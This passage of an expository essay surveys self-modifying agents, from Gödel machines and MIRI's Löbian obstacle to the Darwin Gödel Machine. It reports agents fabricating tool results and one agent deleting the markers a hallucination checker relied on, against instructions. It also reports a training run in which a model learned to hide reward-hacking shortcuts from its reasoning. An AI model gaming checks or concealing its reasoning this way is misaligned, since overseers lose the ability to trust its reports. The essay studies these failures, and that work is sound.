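A quite different argument for the conclusion that people can't foresee what enhancement will mean for them comes from the philosophy of choice. Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non‑)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, base it on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience. An experience is transformative in Paul's sense if it teaches you something that you could not have learned otherwise and also changes what you care about. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. You can read about parenthood, but you can't know beforehand what it will be like to love this child, and your preferences will probably change once you do. The argument has three premises:

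1. A choice is rational by your own values only if you have enough relevant information about its outcome.
2. You cannot have enough relevant information about a transformative experience before you undergo it.
3. Some enhancements would be transformative experiences or would lead to them.

It follows that it may sometimes be impossible in principle to choose an enhancement rationally.

Lyreskog and McKeown illustrate the first premise with a game show. You want to win as much money as possible and must choose between an orange, fluffy box and a purple, shiny one. You know plenty about the boxes, but none of it helps you choose until somebody tells you how colour or fluffiness relates to the money.

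The authors acknowledge that the first two premises are largely matters of definition, so a good deal depends on the third. They do not claim that most enhancements are transformative, and their examples are radical, such as having an IQ of 500, feeling as much empathy for strangers as for one's family, or joining one's mind to others. Losing a limb may also be transformative, but many people have described what it is like, whereas nobody has ever had an IQ of 500.

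Lyreskog and McKeown think that testimony from the first few people to undergo the enhancement would not solve the problem. They compare the enhancement to seeing the Earth from space, which many astronauts have described as a profound change in how they see humanity. These reports reduce the uncertainty for later astronauts, but the experience seems no less transformative for them. It also affects people differently. After returning from the Moon, Buzz Aldrin felt that he had no goal worth pursuing, and struggled with alcoholism for years.

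This reply is only partly convincing. From reports, you can learn how many people regretted an experience, whether they kept their friends, and whether they would do it again, but not what the experience will be like. That may be enough if you care mainly about these things, but it helps little if you want to choose by imagining your future life from the inside, which is how Paul thinks we naturally want to make such decisions.

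Lyreskog and McKeown concede that you can rationally choose a transformative enhancement to find out what it is like, to change for the sake of changing, or to join a group whose members have it. But they say that advocates of enhancement rarely give these reasons and usually promise that it will make life better. One could also object that enhancement may be rational for humanity even if it is not rational for the individual. Persson and Savulescu, for example, have argued that we need moral enhancement to prevent the end of civilisation. Lyreskog and McKeown reply that the lack of a personal reason still weakens the case for enhancement. This seems doubtful, because people often have good reasons to do things for others without knowing how it will feel.

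A harder objection is that refusing an enhancement also means choosing without enough information. Lyreskog and McKeown answer that you can rationally stay as you are, because you know what that is like. But to know that staying is better, you must compare it with the alternative. If somebody offers you £50 or a closed box, you can't work out which is better just from knowing what £50 is worth. If the value of the enhancement is unknowable, the argument gives no more support to refusing than to accepting.

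The philosopher Nicholas Agar goes further, arguing that radical enhancement is irrational for human beings because it would replace experiences they value with ones that mean less to them. Lyreskog and McKeown object that people's values differ and that some may prefer the unknown. They don't want to ban transformative enhancements, since we allow people to have children, which is also transformative. They suggest that people get support from others in making the decision, like the groups that already exist for prospective parents.

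You could perfectly predict everything your enhanced self will do and still not know what it will be like to be that person, so the problem is not mainly one of prediction. The argument therefore applies only to an agent that values outcomes partly by how it will experience them. An agent that wants only to win as much money as possible on the game show needs to know only how much money an enhancement will bring. The argument doesn't involve provability, and it would be the same if arithmetic were complete.

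### What augmented minds might conceive

If enhancement could give people new concepts, they might not be able to list its possible effects beforehand. David Wolpert, who proved the theorems about inference devices, discusses this possibility in his essay *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022). He compares us to a paramecium, a single-celled organism that cannot answer questions about physics or even conceive of a question. He asks whether understanding reality might require other ideas, as basic as that of a question, that we are equally unable to conceive.

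Wolpert suspects this partly because of the form of human mathematics. Every proof is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet. Human language has the same form, and it evolved for purposes such as talking round a campfire. He finds it suspicious that a tool made for conversation could also describe all of reality. Writing and computers have greatly extended our abilities, but he thinks they may not have added any new kind. If so, augmented people might remain within the same limits.

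He also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Every other species on Earth lacks some ability needed to understand reality fully, so we probably do too. By Laplace's rule of succession, if n cases in a row have lacked something, the chance that the next one has it is 1/(n + 2), which for a billion species is about one in a billion. But the same reasoning would show that we almost certainly can't do algebra, since no other species can.

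Wolpert uses Gödel's theorems at one point, inferring from the endless series of ever stronger theories that however we augment our brains, there could be minds that prove things we cannot. Later he sets this aside, together with Turing's and Rice's results, because we can describe these limits and so can at least conceive of what we are missing. He is more interested in what we could not even describe. His argument for such things rests on evolution and the history of language, and does not depend on Gödel's theorems.

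We may be able to predict things we cannot conceive. If a program can simulate an augmented person, someone with enough time could work out by hand every word that person will write, just as they could work out Deep Blue's moves. They would predict the words correctly without understanding them, so they could not judge whether the writing was true.

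## From programs that prove their improvements to programs that test them (2003 to 2026)

Programs that change themselves are easier to study than augmented people, because a program can read its own code and every change it considers. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used this to design the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be an improvement. Researchers have since built self-rewriting programs that test whether a change is an improvement instead of proving it.

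### How a Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine is an ordinary computer whose program can rewrite itself. It runs for a number of time steps and receives numerical rewards along the way. It tries to maximise its utility, usually the total reward it can expect in its remaining time. The program has two parts, which share the computer's time. The solver deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for a proof that the machine should rewrite its program.

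The searcher reasons from axioms that describe:

- how each instruction changes the computer's memory
- the initial program, including the searcher itself
- whatever the designers know about the environment, which may be only a range of probabilities
- which events bring rewards, and what actions cost
- the utility function.

It also has the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as a two-line Python program can print itself.

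The search then goes as follows:

1. The searcher runs a small program that writes a proof line by line. Each new line must be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a rule, or record something the machine has just read in its own memory.
2. The small program also writes a candidate rewrite.
3. The searcher checks whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem", which has the form

   utility of switching to the rewrite at time t > utility of carrying on at time t.

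4. If it is, and there is still time, the machine waits until t and runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the solver and the searcher.

Because the machine can record what is in memory, it can run a subroutine and use the output as a theorem. Schmidhuber notes that this is sometimes the fastest way to find out what a program will do. It doesn't work for everything, though. For example, the machine cannot read the pointer that tracks the current instruction, because reading the pointer changes it.

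The proof only has to show which utility is higher, not calculate either one exactly. If a rewrite would double the speed of a subroutine with almost no drawbacks, it may be easy to prove that making the rewrite has the higher utility, even though nobody can say how much reward the machine will eventually collect.

### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. Carrying on without the rewrite includes continuing the search and using whatever it finds. If a better rewrite were worth waiting for, carrying on would therefore have the higher utility, and the target theorem would be false. For example, if the machine has to buy food before the shops close at 8.30, a rewrite that sends it out now by a mediocre route has higher utility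 than a search for the perfect route that ends at nine.

This is weaker than "globally optimal" may suggest, because a far better program may exist that the searcher would never find, or would find too late. The theorem also needs the axioms to be true, although Schmidhuber assumes only that they are consistent. The machine therefore foresees the effects of a rewrite only as well as its axioms describe the world. For example, if an axiom wrongly says that the shops close at nine, the machine may prove that it should do something else first, and then arrive after they have closed.

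Schmidhuber was often asked what would stop a later rewrite from being destructive. He answered that the utility of the present rewrite already includes the effects of all the later ones it leads to, so the proof covers them too. The Löbian obstacle can make such a proof hard to get when the new version will itself act on proofs. The machine may change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is better according to its present utility function.

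### What incompleteness costs the machine

Because a Gödel machine acts only on proofs, it ignores every useful rewrite whose benefit it cannot prove. Schmidhuber says that one can construct environments and utility functions for which no target theorem is provable. For example, suppose that a machine runs forever and has a utility of 1 if it carries on as before. A rewrite would raise its utility to 2, or lower it to 0 if a search through all proofs from the machine's axioms ever found a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the rewrite is an improvement. But to prove this, the machine would have to prove its own axioms consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out, so it will never make the rewrite.

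In this example, the machine misses an opportunity to improve and goes on as before, with no unforeseen effect. Incompleteness can cause an agent that has true axioms and requires proof before changing itself to miss improvements, but it does not expose the agent to harmful surprises.

The example also depends on the agent running forever. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about Rice's theorem, which concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a typical Gödel machine will encounter only a limited number of events. If the machine's lifespan is known and its axioms fully describe a computable environment, the target theorem is about finitely many steps, so a theory with enough arithmetic can in principle prove or refute it.

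A more pressing problem is that the machine may run out of time. Its initial searcher tries all the proof-writing programs in turn, giving longer ones a smaller share of the time. Schmidhuber proves that this search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best such program would take alone. But if that program has 20 instructions, each chosen from a set of 10, the factor is around 10²⁰. Even if the program needed only a thousand steps, and the computer performed a billion steps per second, the search could take about three million years. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it has to use the slow searcher to find that first rewrite.

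Schmidhuber thinks these restrictions should not worry us, because humans cannot do much either when a rewrite cannot be proved useful. This seems wrong. Doctors prescribe many drugs because trials showed that they work, though nobody has derived this from the axioms of chemistry. A Gödel machine could also learn from trials, since it can prove statements about expected rewards, but only if its axioms already specify how past trial results bear on future results.

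### Agents that do and do not anticipate change

A Gödel machine takes into account how its rewritten program will behave and judges that behavior by its present utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed why an agent needs to do both.

In their model, each action consists of a move in the world and a choice of the policy the agent will follow next. A policy is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. In another version, the agent chooses its next utility function, which determines its policy. The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and it multiplies future utility by a factor γ, which is less than 1, for each step it has to wait.

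Let u and π be the agent's current utility function and policy, and let u′ and π′ be the ones that an action would install. E stands for the expected value, and V(π) for the value of following π from the next step on. Everitt and colleagues compare three types of agent:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to follow | Value of an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Its current policy | E[u′ + γV(π)] |
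| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | E[u + γV(π)] |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | Its future policy | E[u + γV(π′)] |

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent types the command because it can then expect 1 + γ + γ² + …, the most it could get. From then on it has no reason to play well, and in the worst case cares only about survival. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it assumes that it will play the same moves whether or not it types the command, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent still cares about winning and foresees that it would play worse after typing the command, so it refuses.

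Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. A new policy that would act badly after some observation has a lower expected value than the old one, because the agent gives every observation a positive probability. An optimal agent would therefore not adopt it. A policy it does adopt may still act badly in situations that the agent's own choices prevent. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The newer theorem is more reassuring because it covers all optimal policies.

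The paper concludes that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. "Harmless" here is judged by the original utility function. If the designers got that function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they wanted the function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent will want to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports a win.

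The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly which policy each action installs and that it can calculate the expected utility of following that policy. Everitt and colleagues regard relaxing the first of these assumptions as an important next step. Their result explains why an agent needs to foresee the effects of changing itself, but not how a real agent could do so.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

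According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible Gödel machine remained out of reach until powerful agents based on language models appeared. But the systems that then became feasible do not prove their improvements. The best known is described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who dropped proof because they consider it impossible in practice, without restrictive assumptions, to prove that a change to an AI system is beneficial. For instance, a new testing tool that helps a programming agent in one setup may confuse an agent in another. To prove that the tool helps, one would need axioms describing how a language model will respond to it on future tasks. Nobody has such axioms, so proof is out of reach even before Gödel's incompleteness theorems become relevant.

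The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single agent, a Python program that gives a language model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent can rewrite the program but not the model. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that have high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
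3. The new agent attempts programming tasks from a benchmark, ten at first and more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

A Gödel machine would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps agents that score lower than their parents, in case their descendants score higher. The best agent in the main experiment descended from two such agents.

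Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds each on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, a benchmark of tasks in several programming languages. They also tested the resulting agents with other language models and on the benchmark the agents had not evolved on.

| Evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
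| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The improvements were ones a good programmer might have added. The agents learned to replace part of a file without overwriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. When the researchers had the original agent write all the changes, progress soon tapered off. The system also did worse when it always built on its latest version instead of keeping an archive.

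Testing can overstate an improvement, because the agent that scores highest among dozens may owe part of its score to luck. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the best agent scored 38.0%, while the first agent scored about 14%. On the full benchmark, the first agent again scored about 14%, but the best agent scored only 30.7%, so the improvement was about 30% smaller than on the 50 tasks.

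### What went wrong in the runs

The language model sometimes wrote out a command and made up its result instead of running it. In one log it listed six tests as having all passed in 0.001 seconds and explained what each one checked, although it had not run any of them. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which took part in the research, adds that these logs became part of the text the agent worked from. The agent later treated its changes as having passed the tests.

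The researchers then asked the system to solve this problem. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its program wrote special markers into the log. A model that invented results tended to imitate the markers in its own text, where a checking program could find them. Agents were scored from 0 to 2, and a 2 meant that the checker found no invented results and the agent had used tools every time.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by honest means. Its ancestors had tried such methods as deleting invented tool use from the model's output. Another agent got a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an explicit instruction not to change them. This left the problem unsolved but prevented the checker from detecting it.

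Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker's code from the agents, but not the markers the checker relied on. They hid the code because they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it. They compare the result to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Later work examines which changes an automatic check can reliably judge, but the problem here was simpler, since the agent could alter the evidence. Because the system records every change, the researchers could find the few lines responsible and see what those lines did.

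### Successors in 2026

The original system could not change how it maintained its archive or chose parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends it by putting the agent that performs tasks and the agent that modifies other agents into one editable program. The new system can therefore change how it generates improvements and work on tasks other than programming. It still evaluates its agents by testing them.

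The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber helped to develop, chooses which agents to build on differently. An agent's own score may not predict well how good its descendants will be. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the system therefore uses a measure called clade-level metaproductivity, where a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under reasonable assumptions, anyone who knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine.

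The theorem indicates what tests leave out. The true value depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so the system has to estimate it from those it has already produced. Schmidhuber wanted to settle by proof whether a change would turn out well in the long run, but here that becomes a statistical question. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues this work with a method based on comparing agents.

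### Self-reference that nobody built in

Schmidhuber had to give his machine axioms about its own code, but the developers of today's language models gave them no such axioms. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, remarks that AI systems now outperform most humans at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and that nobody needed to build self-reference into them, except in the instructions that tell a model about its role. Their ability to talk about themselves came from the same training that lets them talk about Pokémon and plate tectonics.

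Many readers of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, including Aaronson, came away thinking that self-reference would be the secret of intelligence. Aaronson points out that the most famous uses of self-reference in logic and computer science were to prove negative results, such as that no algorithm solves the halting problem. A reader objected that developers use models to supervise the training of other models, which is at least a limited form of self-examination.

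Aaronson's remark does not exempt these systems from the theorems. He compares them to computers, which can run programs on their own code without being specially built to do so, and the diagonal argument applies to computers. But a language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so it is hard to say which formal theory Gödel's theorems would apply to. Looking at such a system's training is usually a more useful way to explain why it has changed unexpectedly.

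### A penalty that reached the wrong text

Google described such a case in October 2026. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. Somebody who read only the reasoning might have thought that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were about four times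 as many unmentioned ones at the end of training as at the start.

A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them. In this run, training reduced mentions of shortcuts more than the shortcuts themselves. Google compared the run with a similar one in which the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning. That model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in the first run.

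Google's developers made this change, not the model itself, but an agent that designed its own training could make the same mistake. The developers did not foresee the effect because they did not realise that the penalty covered the reasoning. If they had known, they could have guessed the direction of the effect but probably not its size, and stronger axioms would not have told them the size either. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere.

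## Why an agent cannot prove that its successor reasons soundly (2011 to 2015)

A designer who tests a new version of an agent learns how it performs on the test tasks, but much less about the versions it will go on to build. This problem would not arise if the agent could prove in advance that all its successors will behave well. *AI reflection problem*, a post written after a 2011 talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the aim as an AI that proves things about its own proofs and changes itself accordingly, without losing its ability to make further changes. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley found that the natural way of doing this fails, even when the change is trivial.

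### Approving a successor without predicting it

MIRI's *New report* (2015) argues that theories of self-improvement should respect the Vingean principle, by which an agent reasons about a smarter successor's actions in abstract terms. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue's programmers, who trusted their program without knowing which moves it would make against Kasparov. They understood how it searched for moves and could conclude that it was trying to win and was good at it.

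The principle rules out some standard methods of decision theory. In backward induction, for example, an agent works out the best last action for every possible situation, then the best second-to-last action, and so on back to the present. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* notes that such an agent needs a plan for every contingency before it can take its first action. A chess program that worked this way would have to solve the whole game before making its first move.

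In a formal theory, an agent can follow the principle by proving general statements. It doesn't prove "my successor will turn left at the junction". It proves "whatever my successor does at the junction will be at least as good as stopping". If the successor acts only on proofs, the natural argument is:

1. The successor takes an action only if it has proved that the action is good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
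3. Therefore every action the successor takes is good.

The agent can confirm line 1 by reading the successor's code, but line 2 causes the problem. MIRI's researchers considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, though they did not expect real agents to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

### A faster proof checker

Suppose a Gödel machine has a slow subroutine for checking proofs and finds a faster one that always gives the same verdicts. The new version of the machine would be identical in every other way, but it would check more proofs in the same time and so might find better rewrites.

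However, the new version will also act on those extra proofs. Before the machine can prove that the change is an improvement, it has to show that none of them will lead to a harmful rewrite. An outside observer who trusts the machine's axioms can see this, since valid proofs from true axioms have true conclusions. The machine cannot use this argument, because it cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, any of the extra proofs could wrongly conclude that a disastrous rewrite is useful.

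If the new version will examine only a limited number of proofs, the machine could check all of them first. But it would then have done its successor's work with the slow checker, so the faster one would save no time. Alternatively, it could install the faster checker, examine only as many proofs as before, and give the time saved to its solver. To justify this, it only needs to prove that the solver does better with more time.

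An agent may also find it easy to justify changing into a program that doesn't rely on proofs. A commenter on *AI reflection problem* gives the example of a machine that can press a lever to get the maximum reward. The machine can easily prove that it should turn into a program that does nothing but press the lever.

### The suggester-verifier model

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, worked the argument out in a simple model. The agent makes an observation o and then chooses an action a, each from a finite set. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. The agent has a definition of EU but may be unable to calculate its values. It has these components:

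- The fallback policy gives a default action for each observation, such as "do nothing".
- The suggester is a program that may propose another action, a, together with a proof in a theory T of the target theorem: EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback action).
- The verifier checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise the agent takes the fallback action.

Nobody has to trust the suggester, because its proposals have no effect without a valid proof. If everything T proves is true, the agent's expected utility is never lower than that of its fallback policy. Designers who can't write down a policy for solving the world's problems can therefore make the fallback "do nothing", which is unlikely to destroy the world.

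An action in this model includes whatever it does to the agent's own program. The agent must therefore justify a rewrite in the same way as moving an arm. Imagine a robot whose fallback is to stay in its dock, with an expected utility of 0.5. It considers installing new software that also consists of a suggester, a verifier and a fallback policy. After the installation, the robot will see either rain or sunshine, each with a probability of one half. The new fallback action has an expected utility of 0.4 in rain and 0.6 in sunshine. The robot would like to reason as follows:

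1. The expected utility of installing the software is the average of what the new version achieves in rain and in sunshine.
2. If the new version always used its fallback policy, this average would be 0.5, the same as for staying in the dock.
3. In either weather, the new version will take its fallback action or an action for which it has a proof of the target theorem.
4. If it has a proof of the target theorem, then the target theorem is true.
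5. So the new version achieves at least 0.4 in rain and at least 0.6 in sunshine.
6. So installing the software has an expected utility of at least 0.5, which is the target theorem the robot needed.

(Fallenstein and Soares also allow for the chance that something interferes with the agent before its next observation.) The designers used the same argument to convince themselves that the original robot was safe. Every line except the fourth follows from facts about the environment or from the new version's code. The fourth is a reflection principle, □φ → φ, for the theory the new version uses.

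### The Löbian obstacle

An agent would usually want its successor to keep using the same theory, T. The agent must then prove in T that if T proves a target theorem, the theorem is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for target theorems that it already proves.

The diagonal lemma allows an axiom to refer to the theory it belongs to, so the designers could add the reflection principle for T to T itself as an axiom. T would then prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. The agent could prove any target theorem, including one for driving into a river.

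Limiting the new axiom to target theorems doesn't help much. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every target theorem the successor could need, so every possible action in every situation would be at least as good as the fallback. This can be true only if the fallback policy is the worst possible policy.

Without the axiom, the agent cannot complete its argument, so it rejects software that its designers can see is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) had already described this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They study agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

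The obstacle blocks this argument, but another proof may exist. The robot in the example has only two kinds of weather to consider. If the new suggester always stops, the robot can work out in T what the new version will do in each. Where the new version takes an action because of a proof in T, the robot can use that proof to show that the action is good, without having to trust the new version. But the robot has then predicted both of its successor's decisions, contrary to the Vingean principle. It could not do this for a successor that will make an unlimited number of decisions. Incompleteness therefore creates this obstacle for agents that cannot do all their successor's thinking in advance.

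Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to carry on being such an agent, so the machine has to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. But it cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, in which case it might "prove", if it carries on, that it should adopt any policy at all, including, by luck, the best one. It therefore cannot prove that anything is strictly better than carrying on.

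### Continue, quit or explode

*A simple model of the loebstacle* shows the same difficulty in a game for an endless line of agents, numbered from 0. On its turn, an agent can quit, explode or continue. Quitting ends the game with a payoff of 0, and exploding ends it with a payoff of −10. Continuing earns 1 for agent 0, 1/2 for agent 1, 1/4 for agent 2 and so on, and passes the turn to the next agent. Each agent wants the largest total from its own turn onwards. If they all continue, agent 0's total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so they should all continue.

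Each agent has a list of claims such as "exploding yields at least 1" or "quitting yields at least 0". It goes through them from the highest payoff to the lowest and takes the action in the first claim it can prove in PA. Suppose agent 1's list starts with "exploding yields at least 1", which is false. If PA is consistent, agent 1 will find no proof of this claim and will not explode. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that agent 1 will not explode. Agent 0 therefore cannot rule out that continuing yields 1 − 10 = −9. It can prove that quitting yields 0, so it quits.

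If every agent's list instead starts with a suitable claim about continuing, and PA proves that the lists have this form, all the agents continue. PA can show that if it proves that all the agents continue, then they do, so by Löb's theorem it proves that they all continue. This is a fragile basis for trust, because it depends on the order in which the agents consider their options.

### The procrastination paradox

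Now suppose an agent does trust its successors completely. It wants somebody to press a certain button at some time, but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. Its fallback is to press. The agent reasons:

1. If I wait, my next version will either press the button or wait.
2. If it waits, it will have proved that a later version will press the button.
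3. Whatever it proves is true.
4. So some version will press the button in either case, and waiting is as good as pressing.

The agent waits. Every later version reasons the same way and waits too, so the button is never pressed. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

If line 3 comes from adding the reflection principle for T to T, then T is inconsistent, and the agent's error is unsurprising. But the argument requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning enough, and doesn't depend on the details of formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares report that two separate attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle also failed because of versions of this argument, even though one of them used probabilities instead of proofs.

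An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot use line 3, so it has no proof that waiting is as good as pressing the button, and it presses the button by default. The same missing premise makes the robot reject safe software, but here it leads the agent to complete its task. An agent that trusts its successors too little turns down harmless changes, while one that trusts them too much may put off an important task for ever. Fallenstein and Soares therefore warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring back the paradox.

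The agent's reasoning goes wrong because every version relies on the next to press the button, so none does. A deadline removes the paradox, because the version that reaches the last step has no successor to rely on and presses the button. A reader of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* found the paradox hard to take seriously because infinite situations seem so unlikely and so many methods of reasoning fail in them. But a deadline alone may not help much, because the agent could still wait until the last of a million days. A preference for pressing the button sooner also removes the paradox.

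### A chain of theories that runs out

The simplest way round the obstacle is to let the successor use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the reflection principle for Tₙ. Turing studied this kind of sequence, but here each successor uses a theory lower in the sequence than its predecessor's. Logicians can prove all these theories consistent if they assume the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which is a certain very large infinite set.

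An agent that uses T₇ can prove that whatever T₆ proves is true, so it can approve a successor that uses T₆. This successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

Starting with a higher-numbered theory only postpones the end of the sequence. Even starting with Tω, which combines all of these theories, doesn't help. An agent using Tω can trust a successor that uses T₇ or T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, but it has to choose one of them, and each successor after that must use a lower-numbered theory. Each rewrite also reduces what the agent can prove. For example, T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, but T₆ cannot prove this.

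The problem also affects agents that don't want to change. In the suggester-verifier model, an agent must justify even continuing to run the same program, and an agent using T₇ cannot prove in T₇ that it will go on reasoning soundly. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* calls an extreme case the AI suicide problem. An agent with a strict safety requirement may want to destroy itself because it can't prove that it will be safe in future.

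### A chain that never runs out

Marcello Herreshoff found an endless sequence of theories in which each trusts the next, now known as Marcello's Waterfall. Theory number n contains PA and the following axiom for each sentence φ:

"If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and theory n + 1 proves φ, then φ."

If ZFC is consistent, each theory can prove that its own number does not code such a proof, so an agent using that theory can trust the next one completely. These theories are consistent, but they prove that ZFC is inconsistent, which is presumably false. An agent that uses them also never presses the button, because each version of the agent still trusts the next about everything.

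Fallenstein showed in 2013 that the theories in an endless sequence can all be sound if each trusts the next only about statements of the form "for every number k, ψ(k)", where a program can check ψ for any particular k. Many claims that something will never happen have this form. For example, "for every k, the AI does not destroy the world in the first k steps" has it if a program can simulate the environment.

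One can construct such a sequence by weakening the axiom in Herreshoff's. Let Tₙ be PA plus this single axiom:

"If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent."

Tₙ can check the number n, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. This is enough for an agent that reasons in Tₙ to trust Tₙ₊₁ when it proves that something never happens. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved that the successor never deletes a file, but the successor deleted one at step 5,000. Tₙ₊₁ could also prove that the deletion happens, by tracing the program up to that step, so it would be inconsistent.

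The theories are also consistent if ZFC is. Suppose Tₙ were inconsistent. PA would then refute the extra axiom of Tₙ, so n would not code a contradiction in ZFC, and Tₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent too. The same argument would apply to n + 1, n + 2 and so on. The finitely many numbers below n can be checked directly, so no number would code a contradiction in ZFC. But ZFC can carry out this argument itself, starting from the contradiction in Tₙ, so it would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

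An agent that trusts its successors only about "never" claims also escapes the procrastination paradox. "A later version will press the button" is a claim that something will eventually happen, and a consistent theory can prove such a claim even when it is false. For example, PA plus ¬Con(PA) proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will eventually find one. Knowing that its successor's theory is consistent therefore gives the agent no reason to believe that a later version will press the button, so it presses the button itself.

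The restriction to "never" claims is less severe than it looks. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent whose rewards are between 0 and 1 at each step and count for less the later they come. To compare two actions, the agent has to compare two infinite sums of discounted rewards. The first sum is at least as large as the second exactly when the following holds for all numbers s and t:

rewards from the first action up to step s + the most that could still follow ≥ rewards from the second action up to step t.

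For example, if the rewards at successive steps count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after step 10 is worth at most 1/1,024. If a program can calculate the expected reward at each step, it can check the inequality for any particular s and t. Each theory in the sequence therefore trusts the next about this comparison. Fallenstein and Soares say this leads to a result like the one for their original model, but they don't give all the details.

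The agent still loses some strength at every rewrite. Tₙ can prove every "never" claim that Tₙ₊₁ proves, and it also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove. But the agent can go on losing strength forever without losing all of it, because every theory in the sequence includes PA. Alexander's theorem that a chain of lone designers must end does not apply here, because it assumes that each designer knows its creation to be truthful about ordinals, which is much more than knowing that the creation's theory is consistent.

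### Trusting an exact copy

With another method, called model polymorphism, the agent doesn't have to change its theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified number. It also has an axiom to the effect that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

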